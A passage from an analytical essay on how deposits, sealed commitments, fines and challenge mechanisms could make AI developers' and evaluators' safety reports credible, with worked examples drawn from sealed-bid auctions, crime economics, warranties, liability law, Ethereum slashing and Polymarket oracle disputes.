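Suppose a buyer's value for the item is at least *x* with probability 1/*x*², the fine is 100, and the best bid opened so far is 1,000. The seller adds a fake commitment to 1,100 to the list that it sends to the last buyer. If that buyer values the item at more than 1,100, it pays 1,100 instead of 1,000. If its value is between 1,000 and 1,100, the seller hides the fake bid and loses 100. A last buyer whose value is above 1,000 has a (1,000/1,100)², or about 83%, chance of having a value above 1,100, so the seller gains about 65 on average. The last buyer sees nothing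 unusual. For any fine, this is profitable if the best opened bid is high enough.

According to Ganesh and Zhang, Chitra, Ferreira and Kulkarni (2023) closed this gap by moving the auction to a public ledger, where all commitments appear before anyone opens theirs. The auction is then fully credible for these distributions. For the ten buyers in the earlier calculation, a deposit of 80 times the monopoly reserve is enough. Both multiples come from formulas for a sufficient deposit, so smaller deposits may also work.

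With a single item and a monotone hazard rate, the same fine works on private channels and on a ledger. With several identical items, the two differ again, because the seller can privately show one fake bid to several buyers. By hiding that bid, it may save several sales for a single fine. Ganesh and Zhang prove that for *k* items, a deposit of *k* times the monopoly reserve is enough to offset this advantage.

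Ledgers charge fees, and some outcomes become public without a ledger. In *Foundations of Platform-Assisted Auctions*, Chung, Wu and Shi give the example of Super Bowl advertising slots, whose winners everyone sees on television. They also distinguish the seller from the platform that runs the auction, which the earlier papers treat as one party, because a platform can cheat the seller as well as the buyers. They want buyers to bid truthfully and the platform to gain nothing by colluding with a buyer. They prove that no auction without a public channel can achieve both if the participants lack certified keys or the seller is offline during the auction. An outside evaluator is in much the same position as the platform, because it can tell the developer one thing and the developer's customers another.

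### Who should receive the money

In Ferreira and Weinberg's scheme, the fine goes to the winning buyer, while Ganesh and Zhang's scheme burns it by sending it where nobody can ever spend it. The seller's incentives are the same in both cases, as long as none of the money returns to the seller. A claimant that secretly controls the recipient of its forfeited deposit therefore risks nothing.

Burning is simple on a ledger, where everyone can see that the money has gone. If a seller on private channels can't prove that it burned a fine, it has to pay each winner to convince them, so one hidden bid may cost it several fines. Paying the audience also compensates people who relied on the claimant, which burning can't do. But it gives the audience a reason to want the claimant to fail to open its commitment, and some members may be able to cause that failure.

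### Holding an opening to ransom

Suppose the developer with the sealed March report will lose $10 million if it does not open it by 30 September. Anyone who can prevent the opening until 1 October can demand almost $10 million to allow it, and the developer saves money by paying. The blackmailer could be an employee with the only copy of the nonce, or a business partner whose consent the developer needs to publish, such as a software maker protected by an embargo. A larger deposit makes staying silent more expensive for the developer, but it also raises the ransom others can demand.

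If the blocker is also the recipient of the deposit, it can block the opening and collect the full $10 million without negotiating. Burning the deposit removes this motive, because the blocker would then collect nothing by carrying out its threat. The developer may still pay if it expects the blocker to carry out the threat anyway, either from spite or to keep its future threats credible.

Ganesh, Thomas and Weinberg (2024), in *Revisiting the Primitives of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, analyse a similar threat on the Ethereum blockchain. Ethereum burns the basic fee for each transaction, so the miner of the next block earns nothing from that fee when space is plentiful. The miner can threaten to leave out every transaction whose sender has not also paid it privately. It loses nothing if everyone refuses and profits if anyone pays. Their model concerns ordinary transactions, but a claimant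 whose deposit expires within the hour has an unusually strong reason to pay. A long opening period is a good defence because one miner rarely controls many blocks in a row, and the next miner may accept the opening for the normal fee.

Tyagi, Arun and colleagues point out in *Riggs* that a bidder can attack a rival's network connection while bids are being opened, so that the rival loses both its bid and its deposit. Honest bidders can also lose money through an ordinary network failure, and some may stay away for that reason. A rule that excuses genuine failures would protect them, but somebody would have to decide which failures were genuine.

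### Commitments that open without their owner

A timed commitment can be opened without the owner's cooperation. The owner can open it quickly at any time, and anyone else can force it open by running a long calculation. In 2000, Dan Boneh and Moni Naor proposed using such commitments for auctions.

The long calculation is usually repeated squaring. For example, start with 2 and square it ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 at each step. The result is 16. Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra computers don't speed up the calculation. But someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can take a shortcut. Squaring ten times raises 2 to the power 2^10 = 1,024. Because (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, they can replace this exponent with its remainder after dividing by 60, which is 4, and 2^4 = 16. In real use, the modulus (77 here) has hundreds of digits, so nobody else can find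 its factors, and the result of the squarings serves as the key to the message. In Boneh and Naor's version each committer needed its own modulus, but in later versions everybody can share one.

With timed commitments, Tyagi and colleagues' auction finishes correctly even if every bidder disappears after bidding. Blocking an opening only causes delay. Their system still takes deposits, but only to ensure that bidders can pay. Each bidder proves in zero knowledge that its deposit covers its bids, so a single deposit can support bids in several auctions at once without revealing their amounts. Creating a bid took 71 milliseconds on an ordinary computer, but checking it on Ethereum cost about $134 in fees when they wrote.

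Someone also has to run the long calculation. A reward would encourage people to run it, but Tyagi and colleagues warn that a badly chosen reward would also encourage them to block openings to earn it.

Timed commitments suit an auction that ends within hours much better than a report that must stay sealed for six months. The developer would have to guess how fast anyone's hardware could perform the squarings. If an attacker had a chip twice as fast as expected, the working attacks would be readable after three months. The developer also couldn't extend the delay if a software maker needed longer to repair its product, because the puzzle would already be public. The developer could avoid the worst of these problems by using a timed commitment only for the score and an ordinary one for the attacks.

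### From bids to findings

The auction translates fairly directly into the language of testing:

| Auction | Private evaluation |
|---|---|
| Seller | Claimant |
| Buyers | Audience |
| Bid | Finding |
| Fake bid | Spare commitment, made in case it proves useful |
| Hiding a bid | Leaving a commitment closed |
| Extra revenue from a fake bid | Benefit of being believed about a favourable finding |

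Suppose the evaluator whose useless training method has a 5% chance of looking effective in any one run must register each run beforehand with a deposit *D*, which it gets back by opening the result. If an apparent success is worth *V* to the evaluator and staying silent about a failure costs it only the deposit, another run gains *V* with probability 0.05 and loses *D* with probability 0.95. The evaluator therefore has no incentive to keep trying for a lucky result if *D* is more than *V*/19. For a success worth $1 million, that is about $53,000 per run. For the developer whose system has a 30% chance of producing a reassuring score, the deposit would have to be about $429,000 per run if a success were worth the same amount.

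These figures depend on *V*, and Ferreira and Weinberg's rule of using the monopoly reserve can't replace them. Their proof requires that hiding a bid never raises another buyer's price, which is true when the seller has only one item. Ganesh and Zhang give an example where this condition fails. With a fine of *f* and an honest price of 1, the seller invents two buyers, X and Y, who each bid *f* + 2. It also invents a rule that Y can win only alone, while X can win alongside anybody. When both bids are open, Y's bid doesn't affect what a real buyer pays. When the seller hides X's bid, Y competes directly with the real buyer, who has to pay *f* + 2 if the item is worth that much to them. After paying the fine, the seller keeps 2, twice the honest price, however large *f* is.

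Hidden test runs have the same effect as X's hidden bid, because a success looks more impressive when nobody can see the 19 failures. A larger deposit does help here, because the value of one success doesn't automatically grow with the deposit as the fake bids do. But whoever sets the deposit has to estimate what a flattering result is worth to the claimant, who has an incentive to understate it.

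The two settings differ most in what happens when a party opens something false. In the auction, nobody has to establish which bids were fake, because a seller who opens a fake bid risks losing the sale. A claimant who opens an invented report on time takes no comparable risk and gets its whole deposit back, because the fine applies only to claimants who fail to open their reports.

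## How large must a deposit be to deter a false claim?

A deposit can deter lying if the developer also loses it when an examiner finds the report false. Examiners will miss some false reports and reject some true ones, and these errors limit which deposit sizes are useful.

### The usable range

Suppose the developer deposits *B* dollars with its March commitment and gets the money back in September unless it has broken the terms. Five quantities decide whether the deposit works:

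- *G*, what a liar gains from being believed
- *V*, what an honest claimant gains from being believed
- *p*, the probability that a false report costs its author the deposit
- *q*, the probability that a true report does so by mistake
- *c*, the cost of locking up each dollar, such as interest on a loan

A liar expects to gain *G* − *pB* − *cB*, so lying doesn't pay if

*B* > *G* / (*p* + *c*).

An honest claimant expects *V* − *qB* − *cB*, so it takes part if

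*B* < *V* / (*q* + *c*).

Suppose *G* is $20 million and *V* is $10 million. A dishonest developer may have more at stake because the truth would stop its release, whereas an honest one could still sell its system without being fully believed. Suppose also that *q* is 2% and *c* is 4%, which is six months' interest at 8% a year. If examiners catch 20% of false reports, the deposit must exceed $20 million/0.24, or about $83 million, to deter a liar. Honest developers will accept any deposit below $10 million/0.06, or about $167 million, so any amount between those two figures works.

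If examiners catch only 5% of false claims, deterring a liar takes a deposit of more than $222 million, but honest developers drop out once the deposit reaches $167 million. With a $200 million deposit, only liars would take part, because a liar would still expect to make $2 million while an honest developer would expect to lose $2 million.

A usable range of deposits exists only if (*p* + *c*) / (*q* + *c*) is greater than *G*/*V*. In this example, *p* must be above 8%. When *G* = *V*, the condition reduces to *p* > *q*, meaning that a deposit can separate liars from honest claimants only if liars are more likely to lose it.

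The locking cost falls equally on both, so reducing it widens the gap between them. The table shows how the range changes, in millions of dollars:

| Case | A liar is deterred above | An honest developer takes part below |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 20% | 83 | 167 |
| *p* = 20%, money locked up for two years | 56 | 56 |
| *p* = 20%, only a third of the deposit at risk | 188 | 214 |
| *p* = 5% | 222 | 167 |
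| *p* = 5%, no locking cost | 400 | 500 |

The scheme would therefore work even at a 5% detection rate if the account paid the developer a full market return, though only for a developer that could put up $400 million. A scheme that works with a six-month lock would fail with a two-year lock.

The formulas assume that claimants are risk-neutral, caring only about average gains and losses, and that a liar keeps its gain after losing the deposit. If customers instead cancelled their contracts once an examiner exposed the lie, the liar's average gain would fall to (1 − *p*)*G*. With a 20% chance of detection, this would lower the minimum deposit only from $83 million to $67 million, because four in five liars would still go undetected and keep their full gain.

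### Fines and detection

The liar's side of this calculation comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treats an offence as a gamble in which the offender keeps the income *Y* and pays a fine *f* if convicted. The offender's expected utility is

*pU*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*U*(*Y*),

where *U* measures how much the offender values each level of income. A risk-neutral offender responds only to *p* × *f*, so a 1% chance of losing $100 million deters as well as a 10% chance of losing $10 million. Catching people is expensive, whereas a fine merely moves money from one party to another. Becker concludes that if offenders were risk-neutral, society would do best to catch almost nobody and fine those few enormously.

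That advice fails for deposits because honest claimants have to lock up the money too. As *p* approaches zero in the example, the minimum deposit rises towards $500 million, three times the most an honest developer would accept, so someone has to pay for enough checking to keep *p* above 8%.

Attitudes to risk also matter. Becker cites studies of seven American felonies in which the probability of conviction usually had more effect than the severity of punishment. In his model, this means that the offenders preferred risk. A developer whose survival depends on one release may behave the same way, and better detection would then deter it more than a larger deposit. A cautious claimant responds more to the size of the deposit, but a large deposit may also deter cautious claimants who are honest, because they may refuse to risk $100 million when there is a 2% chance that an examiner makes a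 mistake.

The probability *p* also depends on *B*. Becker mentions that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are severe. An examiner might likewise demand stronger proof for a finding that would cost a company $150 million than for one that would cost it $1 million.

Some designs set the deposit only by what would deter a liar, without considering how much money honest agents must lock up. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of AI agents, assumes an 80.5% chance of detecting a cheat and takes 33% of the cheat's deposit. To deter cheating, the deposit must therefore be about 1/(0.805 × 0.33), or 3.8, times the profit from cheating. Taking all of a smaller deposit would deter a cheat equally well and leave honest agents with less money locked up.

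The error rate *q* depends heavily on what counts as a breach. *A Unifying Hybrid Consensus Protocol* (2019) distinguishes two ways of penalizing people who stake money to help run a blockchain. The first requires proof of deliberate cheating, such as two blocks by the same person for one position in the chain. The second penalizes anyone whose block ends up outside the main chain, which can also happen by accident. A rule against changing a report after March resembles the first, and a rule against misleading reports is closer to the second.

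### Warranties as signals

A warranty is a promise to pay if a claim proves false. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) first applies the unravelling argument to guarantees. If a diamond seller won't promise a refund if the stone weighs less than stated, buyers have reason to assume the worst.

A buyer may be unable to judge how well a machine is built but can easily see whether it breaks down, so the seller can guarantee against breakdowns. Suppose the machine is worth $100 to the buyer if it works and $20 if it fails. A full warranty pays the buyer the $80 difference when it fails. This costs an average of $8 per sale for a seller whose machines fail 10% of the time, and $40 for a seller whose machines fail half the time.

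Grossman shows that a seller cannot profit by offering less than full cover, even if it is the only seller and will never meet the buyer again. A fully covered buyer doesn't care how often the machine fails. If the seller proposes a weaker warranty at a price that looks attractive for a good machine, the buyer can infer that only a seller of worse machines would prefer that deal, and refuses it. In Michael Spence's 1977 model, which Grossman contrasts with his own, many sellers compete, buyers know how warranties relate to quality, and better firms offer larger warranties.

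Like Spence's warranties, a deposit works as a signal because each extra dollar costs a liar more on average (*p* + *c*) than it costs an honest claimant (*q* + *c*). The larger the difference between *p* and *q*, the more the audience can learn from a claimant's willingness to add another dollar. Bauer argues in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) that pledges of this kind can still be informative when AI makes persuasive expert documents almost free to produce. A polished report used to be some evidence of effort, but a careless developer can now produce one as easily as a careful one.

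The developer could tie its deposit to a later event instead of the accuracy of its report. For example, it might forfeit the money if anyone used its system to break into a computer network within a year. Nobody would have to examine the original logs, but someone would still have to trace the break-in to the system. However, the developer might lose the deposit on a safe system because a customer removed its safeguards, or keep the deposit on a dangerous one by luck. Grossman also assumes that buyers cannot affect the chance of a breakdown, whereas an audience that would receive the forfeited deposit might have reason to cause a break-in.

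### Paying people to check

A share of the forfeited deposit can pay for the work of examining the logs, but it also gives a lying developer a way to recover some of its money. If a successful challenger receives a share *s* of the deposit *B* and the rest is burned, a developer that expects to be exposed can have a friendly company file the challenge first. The developer then collects *sB* through that company and loses only (1 − *s*)*B*.

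If the developer can always do this, the minimum deposit becomes

*B* > *G* / (*p*(1 − *s*) + *c*).

With the earlier figures and *p* at 20%, a deposit of $150 million still deters lying if *s* is below 53%. Above that, the developer recovers so much that lying is profitable.

If the examiner's share is too small, nobody will be willing to check. Suppose an examination costs $1 million and, when a report is false, proves it half the time. If one report in 20 is false, the examiner needs a share of at least 27% to cover its costs on average, so any share between 27% and 53% meets both requirements. If only one report in 50 is false, the examiner needs at least 67%, which is above the 53% limit, so no share meets both requirements.

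A deposit that makes false claims rare can also make checking for them unprofitable, which makes lying safer. *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (2023) proposes that checkers also put down deposits, which they lose if they let a false claim through. In its model, raising this penalty lowers the rate of false claims.

Alternatively, the developer could pay in advance for an examination, whatever its result. Suppose the original 20% detection rate came from a 40% chance that anyone checked and a 50% chance that a check proved the lie. A guaranteed examination would raise *p* to 50%. If mistakes rose in proportion, *q* would go from 2% to 5%. With the $1 million fee deducted from both sides' gains, any deposit between about $35 million and $100 million would work. This arrangement would need no reward for challengers, and the developer would gain nothing by challenging itself. But *p*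 would fall again if the developer could choose a lenient examiner.

Blockchain designers have studied self-challenge closely because of optimistic rollups, which process transactions away from the main blockchain and treat a posted result as correct unless somebody challenges it in time. Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, ask when such a system can cover honest challengers' costs and still make a dishonest proposer lose a fixed part of its deposit. If only one challenger can win and the proposer sells the right to go first, the proposer can always outbid everyone by using another account it controls, because the payment comes back to it. Honest challengers then lose whatever they spent on checking.

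A random order helps, but each of *N* challengers has a 1/*N* chance of winning, so the reward must cover *N* times the cost of an initial check, plus the cost of pursuing one challenge to the end. If ten challengers each spend $1 million on the initial check, the reward must exceed $10 million.

Lee and colleagues get better results by dividing the reward equally among all valid challengers. If the reward is a fraction *s* of the deposit *B*, a dishonest proposer that controls a fraction φ of the challengers recovers φ*sB* and loses (1 − φ*s*)*B*. For example, if it controls three of ten challengers and the reward is half the deposit, it loses 85% of the deposit. The proof assumes that the proposer controls fewer than half of the challengers. If it might control almost half, the system must pay out at most 40% of the deposit and burn the rest to guarantee a loss of at least 80%. The payout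 also has to cover every challenger's costs, so having many challengers requires a large deposit.

The assumption of an honest majority is questionable if anyone can open accounts for free. *AgentCity* makes false identities costly by requiring each new agent to lock up 10% of a job's value, so ten false identities tie up an amount equal to the job's full value. For a safety report, a list of approved examiners would limit the developer's options more directly, as long as the developer hasn't secretly paid any of them.

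A liar can also recover money without controlling a challenger. *Hollow Victory* (2025) describes a dishonest proposer that auctions the order in which it will answer challenges. Challengers would otherwise get nothing, so they bid away part of their reward. A developer facing several examiners could similarly offer the decisive log to whichever examiner promised to return the most money.

The reward should not be too small, because a small reward makes an examiner easier to bribe. In *Calyx* (2025), a privacy-preserving rollup design, a checker will stay silent if a bribe exceeds its reward for reporting fraud. With a $150 million deposit and a 30% share, a lone examiner would earn $45 million by exposing the developer, so a $60 million bribe would leave both better off than exposure. If four examiners had independently found the lie, the developer would have to pay at least $180 million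 to silence them, which is more than it stands to lose.

The reward can be small when evidence takes little work to gather. *Incentives in Ethereum's Hybrid Casper Protocol* (2019) describes rules that give the reporter of two conflicting votes 4% of the offender's deposit, and the signed votes prove the offence. An examiner who has to read thousands of pages of logs needs a larger reward.

Many systems also make challengers risk money, to discourage baseless accusations. In *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*, Landis (2023) describes challengers who stake currency and lose it if they are wrong. In the simulated market of *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), a buyer pays a fixed fee to challenge a seller's guarantee and loses the fee if the seller was honest. *A New Incentive Model For Content Trust* (2025) requires a challenger to match the author's entire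 bond. To challenge the developer's report under that rule, an examiner would have to post $150 million. If the winner received 40% of the loser's bond, the challenger would also need to be at least 71% sure of winning. The rule would reduce *q*, but it would also reduce *p* by excluding nearly every examiner. A modest fee seems better suited to expensive technical disputes.

### Claimants that cannot pay

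A developer might promise payment instead of locking up cash, which would reduce *c* to almost nothing, but a promise deters only up to what the developer owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a party with $30,000 that faces liability of $100,000 and behaves as it would if the liability were $30,000. An electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it cannot lose more than it has.

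Bauer points to a second limit on such promises, the amount a court will enforce. Cash placed with a neutral holder avoids the first limit because the money is already there, though a claimant might still dispute the forfeiture in court. The first limit returns if the cash is borrowed. When a developer sets up a subsidiary with no other assets to borrow the deposit, the lender bears the loss if the deposit is forfeited. The audience therefore needs to know whose money it is. One remedy Shavell discusses is to extend liability to a parent company that has assets and can control the subsidiary.

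The deposit needed to deter careless errors depends on how the agreement defines a breach. Shavell compares strict liability, under which a party pays for any harm it causes, with negligence, under which it pays only if it failed to take proper care. Parties with limited assets have a stronger incentive to take care under negligence, because taking care removes their liability entirely. Suppose a second check of the developer's scoring costs $2 million and cuts the chance that an examiner later finds a serious error from 10% to 4%. If any such error forfeits the deposit, the check is worth its cost only when the deposit exceeds about $33 million. If the developer keeps the deposit whenever it has made the check, $20 million is enough. A deliberate liar could make the check just for show, so a rule that excuses careful claimants should still punish invented data.

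An insurer could provide the deposit for a claimant without enough cash. According to Shavell, insurance preserves the incentive to take care if the insurer can observe how careful the client is and charge accordingly. Otherwise, the client may become less careful. In his hypothetical example, a utility worth $200 million has to buy $1 billion of cover and then skips safety inspections because the insurer now bears the loss. An insurer that inspected an evaluator's laboratory would give the audience some extra evidence. But if the insurer charged every evaluator the same premium, an evaluator who lied would lose little.

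### Gains that are very large or unknown

Multiplying *G* and *V* by 1,000 leaves the condition for a usable range unchanged but makes the deposits 1,000 times larger. If a reassuring report is believed and raises the value of a $1 trillion company by 1%, the shareholders gain $10 billion. With a 20% chance of detection, a deposit would have to exceed about $42 billion to deter a lie, and locking up that much for six months would cost almost $1.7 billion. The deposit for this one report would be about twice the $20 billion in damages that *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) uses as a practical test of whether AI companies could pay for a disaster. The paper uses that figure because insurers could feasibly cover most or all of it.

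The gain may also be impossible to estimate. A developer that releases its system two months before its rivals might win a few contracts or dominate the market for years. If such gains have a long enough tail, they resemble the auction values for which no fixed fine is large enough. Capping the gain would help more than raising the deposit. For example, customers could withhold most of their payments until the examination ended, though a lead over competitors is much harder to take back.

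Even without an estimate of *G*, an audience can calculate that a deposit of *B* deters any liar who would gain less than *B* × (*p* + *c*). A $150 million deposit deters lies worth up to $36 million if the chance of detection is 20%, but only those worth up to $13.5 million if it is 5%. Readers therefore learn very little from the size of a deposit unless they also have an estimate of *p*.

### Large firms and small evaluators

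How much a deposit supports a claim depends partly on what the claimant would gain from being believed. Suppose a small evaluator would gain $200,000 from being believed, whether or not its report is true, and has to borrow at a rate that makes *c* 10%. With *p* at 20% and *q* at 2%, any deposit between about $670,000 and $1.7 million works. A $1 million deposit would therefore give the audience good reason to believe the evaluator. The same deposit would give them almost no reason to believe a large developer that stands to gain $20 million from its report, and the developer might regard the money as an advertising expense.

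An evaluator with few assets may refuse to take part because losing $1 million by mistake might close it down, a risk that a large company would ignore. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warns that financial requirements can exclude parties with few assets from activities they should be allowed to pursue. His 1986 article gives the example of a chemical plant that could do millions of dollars of damage, but where an accident is so unlikely that the expected damage is about $100,000. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude owners who had less, even if they were willing to pay that expected cost. A uniform $100 million deposit for safety reports would leave testing to the companies with the most to gain from flattering results.

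Large firms may also risk losing future profit as well as the deposit. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) summarises a model by Klein and Leffler in which sellers maintain quality because they expect profitable sales later. Suppose the developer would lose $50 million in future profit if an examiner condemned its report. At 20% detection, this reduces the minimum deposit from $83 million to about $42 million. An honest developer also has more to lose from a mistake, so its maximum deposit falls from $167 million to $150 million. A new evaluator with no regular customers needs the full deposit, as does an established company that expects to leave the business soon.

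The developer could solve the evaluator's cash problem by lending it the deposit. But if the evaluator didn't have to repay the loan after forfeiting the deposit, it would risk none of its own money, and the developer could treat the loan as part of the price of a favourable report.

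## Who decides that a deposit is forfeited?

The terms of a deposit must state which events forfeit it and what person or procedure determines whether they happened. Some breaches are obvious, such as failing to unseal a report by 1 October. An outsider can check some others by rerunning the test and counting the successes. But someone has to judge whether the developer tried hard enough to get a dangerous result out of its system, and that person can make mistakes or take bribes.

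### Breaches that prove themselves

If a developer signs two statements that contradict each other, anyone who holds both can prove that at least one is false without logs or other evidence. For example, the developer might tell customers that run 17 produced four successes and tell a regulator that it produced fourteen. This works only if both statements identify the same run and give a number. "Our system is safe" and "our system needs strong safeguards" do not formally contradict each other. A developer that gives everyone the same false number would not forfeit its deposit this way.

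Ethereum applies a rule of this kind automatically. Its validators lock up ether, the network's currency, and sign votes on which blocks belong to the chain. Each vote links an earlier checkpoint in the chain to a later one. According to eth2book's *Slashing*, a validator loses part of its stake and its place in the network if it signs:

- two different blocks for the same position in the chain
- two different votes for the same later checkpoint
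- a vote linking two checkpoints, when another of its votes links two checkpoints that lie between them

In each case the validator has contradicted itself, and its signatures prove it. Once somebody includes them in a block, the network checks them and takes the money, whatever the reason for the contradiction.

Slashing is rare. In its report on a September 2025 incident, AMBCrypto put the total since 2020 at fewer than 500 of 1.2 million validators. In that incident 39 validators lost money on one day, though CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing* counted 40. cryptonewz (2025) traces one group of penalties to routine maintenance at Ankr, a company that runs validators for others. Another group of validators had moved from a different operator two months earlier, and investigators suspected that a second copy of their set-up was also signing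 votes. One validator lost 0.3 ether, then worth about $1,300, according to CryptoSlate.

These causes are typical. eth2book reports that, as far as its author can determine, every slashing but one came from an operator running the same keys on two machines, perhaps to guard against breakdowns. The exception was an attack on a service that passes blocks to validators. The low number of cases is weak evidence that slashing deters attackers, since few validators may have wanted to attack. The cases better support the view that an automatic rule mostly catches careless people when most people are honest. For this reason, eth2book's author considers the initial penalty unduly harsh and has argued for removing it.

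Ethereum softens the rule with a second penalty that depends on how many others break it at about the same time. In the version that eth2book describes, a validator with stake *B* loses

min(*B*, 3*SB*/*T*),

where *T* is the total stake on the network and *S* is the stake of all validators slashed within 18 days on either side. If 39 of 1.2 million equal validators are slashed, the formula gives each one with 32 ether a penalty of about 0.003 ether, which the software rounds down to zero. If a third of the network is slashed, each loses everything. The reasoning is that an isolated contradiction is probably an accident, while thousands together may be an attack. A deposit agreement could likewise take a small share for one inconsistent statement and the whole sum for a dozen.

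The person who finds the contradiction may not get the reward. Ethereum's code provides for a finder's reward, but the network doesn't pay it separately, because whoever assembles the next block could copy the evidence and claim the reward. An examiner who finds a developer's two contradictory statements could prevent this by first publishing a commitment to both the statements and the examiner's name.

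A missed deadline, like a duplicated key, can be an honest mistake. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping several copies of its nonce and rehearsing the opening in private, and the agreement can allow a one-week grace period for a small fee.

### Checking a result by repeating the test

The plan the developer registered in February fixes the prompts, tools and scoring. A rerun also needs the system itself and the same questions. Developers often update a system without changing its name, so the developer has to keep a copy of the tested version and publish a hash of its parameters in March. Otherwise the developer can blame any difference in results on an update. If outsiders cannot have a copy, they may have to rerun the evaluation on the developer's computers. They then can't be sure which version they are testing unless the developer can prove it cryptographically.

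Even with the same version, two runs rarely give identical results, because a language model's output is partly random. The agreement therefore needs a statistical rule for how large a difference counts as a breach.

Suppose the developer attempts each of its 100 tasks five times, making 500 trials, and reports 10 passes, or 2%. An examiner repeats all 500 trials and counts 18 passes, or 3.6%. If the true pass rate is exactly 2% and the trials are independent, the chance of 18 or more passes is

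P(*X* ≥ 18) = Σ C(500, *k*) × 0.02^*k* × 0.98^(500−*k*), summed from *k* = 18 to 500,

where C(500, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials from 500. This comes to about 1.3%, or one in 75. Many researchers would call that good evidence against the claim.

But the developer may have claimed only that it saw 10 passes in 500 trials, and that count is also subject to chance. The two runs had 28 passes in total. If nothing changed between them, each pass was about equally likely to fall in either run, so the chance of at least 18 falling in the second run is the chance of getting at least 18 heads in 28 coin tosses, which is about 9%. The 18 passes are strong evidence against a promised rate of 2% but only weak evidence that the developer misreported what happened in March. The agreement has to specify whether the deposit backs the promised rate or the accuracy of the report.

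If it supports a true rate of 2%, the parties can choose a limit by comparing the two possible errors:

| Trials in the rerun | Passes that forfeit the deposit | Chance of forfeiting if the true rate is 2% | Chance of forfeiting if the true rate is 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 18 or more | 1.3% | 71% |
| 500 | 21 or more | 0.1% | 44% |
| 2,000 | 60 or more | 0.2% | 99% |

Raising the limit protects honest developers but lets more false claims through. A longer rerun reduces both errors, and for a deposit of many millions, the extra trials are probably worth their cost.

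These figures also depend on which tasks the examiner uses. Suppose the system always solves two of the 100 tasks and never solves the others. Five attempts at each task would then always give exactly 10 passes, and a rerun with 18 would show that something had changed. If the examiner instead drew 100 new tasks from a large pool in which the system can solve 2%, there would be a 14% chance of drawing at least four solvable tasks, which would give 20 or more passes. An honest developer could lose its deposit because the examiner happened to draw easier tasks.

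Examiners can also select their results. If ten of them each rerun the test on a system with a true rate of 2%, there is a 13% chance that at least one will count 18 or more passes. A challenger should therefore register its rerun before starting, just as the developer did.

### Optimistic oracles

Repeating a test cannot show whether it was a good one. For questions that need judgement, some blockchain systems use an optimistic oracle, a procedure that accepts an answer about the outside world unless somebody challenges it. The best-known example is UMA, which the betting site Polymarket uses to settle bets on events such as elections and wars. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes the steps:

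1. Claim. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a deposit.
2. Challenge window. Others have between two hours and two days to dispute it.
3. Acceptance. If nobody does, the answer becomes final.
4. Vote. Holders of UMA's digital token decide disputed answers within 48 to 96 hours. They commit to their votes before revealing them, and voters on the wrong side lose part of their stake.

On Polymarket, a first challenge to a proposed answer normally restarts the process, and a second sends the question to the vote. In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, Nechepurenko (2026) counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposed answers, or about 1%.

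The procedure is secure only if corrupting the vote costs more than it earns. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker could profit. Suppose the true answer is No, and tokens that pay $1 if the answer is Yes have fallen to 2 cents. The attacker buys 10 million of them for $200,000. Forcing a Yes would earn the attacker $9.8 million, so to be secure, the procedure must make the attacker put at least that much of their own money at risk.

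A vote with no appeal does not guarantee such a loss. As Liu and colleagues explain, the winning vote defines the correct answer, so the rules cannot identify a corrupt majority. If the attacker wins, the penalty for wrong votes falls on truthful voters. The main deterrent is that a visibly corrupt vote might reduce the value of the attacker's own voting tokens. If the attacker held $50 million of them and the price fell by 10%, it would lose $5 million but still make a net gain of $4.8 million.

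Voters who are not corrupt also have a reason to guess how the majority will vote. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralized prediction markets, notes that the truth is usually the obvious answer to agree on, but voters may abandon it if they expect large token holders to vote for something else. It found that five wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA votes and that 13 controlled more than 65%, enough to pass a decision. The survey also notes that if a successful attack lowers the token's price, the next attack is cheaper.

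### What the disputed bets showed

In March 2025, Polymarket had a market with about $7 million in trading on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Liu and colleagues recount that someone proposed resolving the market to Yes although no qualifying agreement existed. Others challenged the proposal, but a vote upheld it despite public evidence that the correct answer was No.

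By contrast, in a dispute over a NASCAR race in July 2025, the oracle rejected an accurate answer because someone had submitted it too early, according to CryptoSlate's *Polymarket $10k bet on NASCAR race turns to $60k dispute*. Liu and colleagues found that premature answers caused more than half of the challenges they studied. Most challenges may therefore have little to do with fraud, and a strict timing rule can punish a claimant who is right.

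In the most costly disputes of 2026, the parties agreed on most of the facts and argued over the wording. On one Polymarket market, traders bet on whether Strategy, a company that holds bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May. The company sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May but disclosed the sale on 1 June. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) reports that Polymarket told voters that confirmation after the deadline did not count. The market settled as No. According to ReadWrite's *Polymarket lawsuit challenges Bitcoin market resolution rules*, two traders sued, alleging that Polymarket had changed the rule after the event. No court has ruled on the allegation.

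*Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026) reports that a market on a permanent peace deal between the United States and Iran had drawn $345 million when it stalled over the word "permanent". The two countries had signed a memorandum that gave them 60 days to negotiate a final agreement. The market settled as Yes. NEWSru.co.il's *Меморандум о прекращении огня между США и Ираном вызвал конфликт* cites one losing trader's calculation that seven holders had more than half the votes, and reports that at least three wallets had both bet on Yes and voted for it.

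Such conflicts of interest are common. The Defiant summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one in five disputes, at least one voter had money on the result. Someone who believes that the answer is Yes may bet on it and vote for it in good faith, but the losers cannot tell that vote from a dishonest one.

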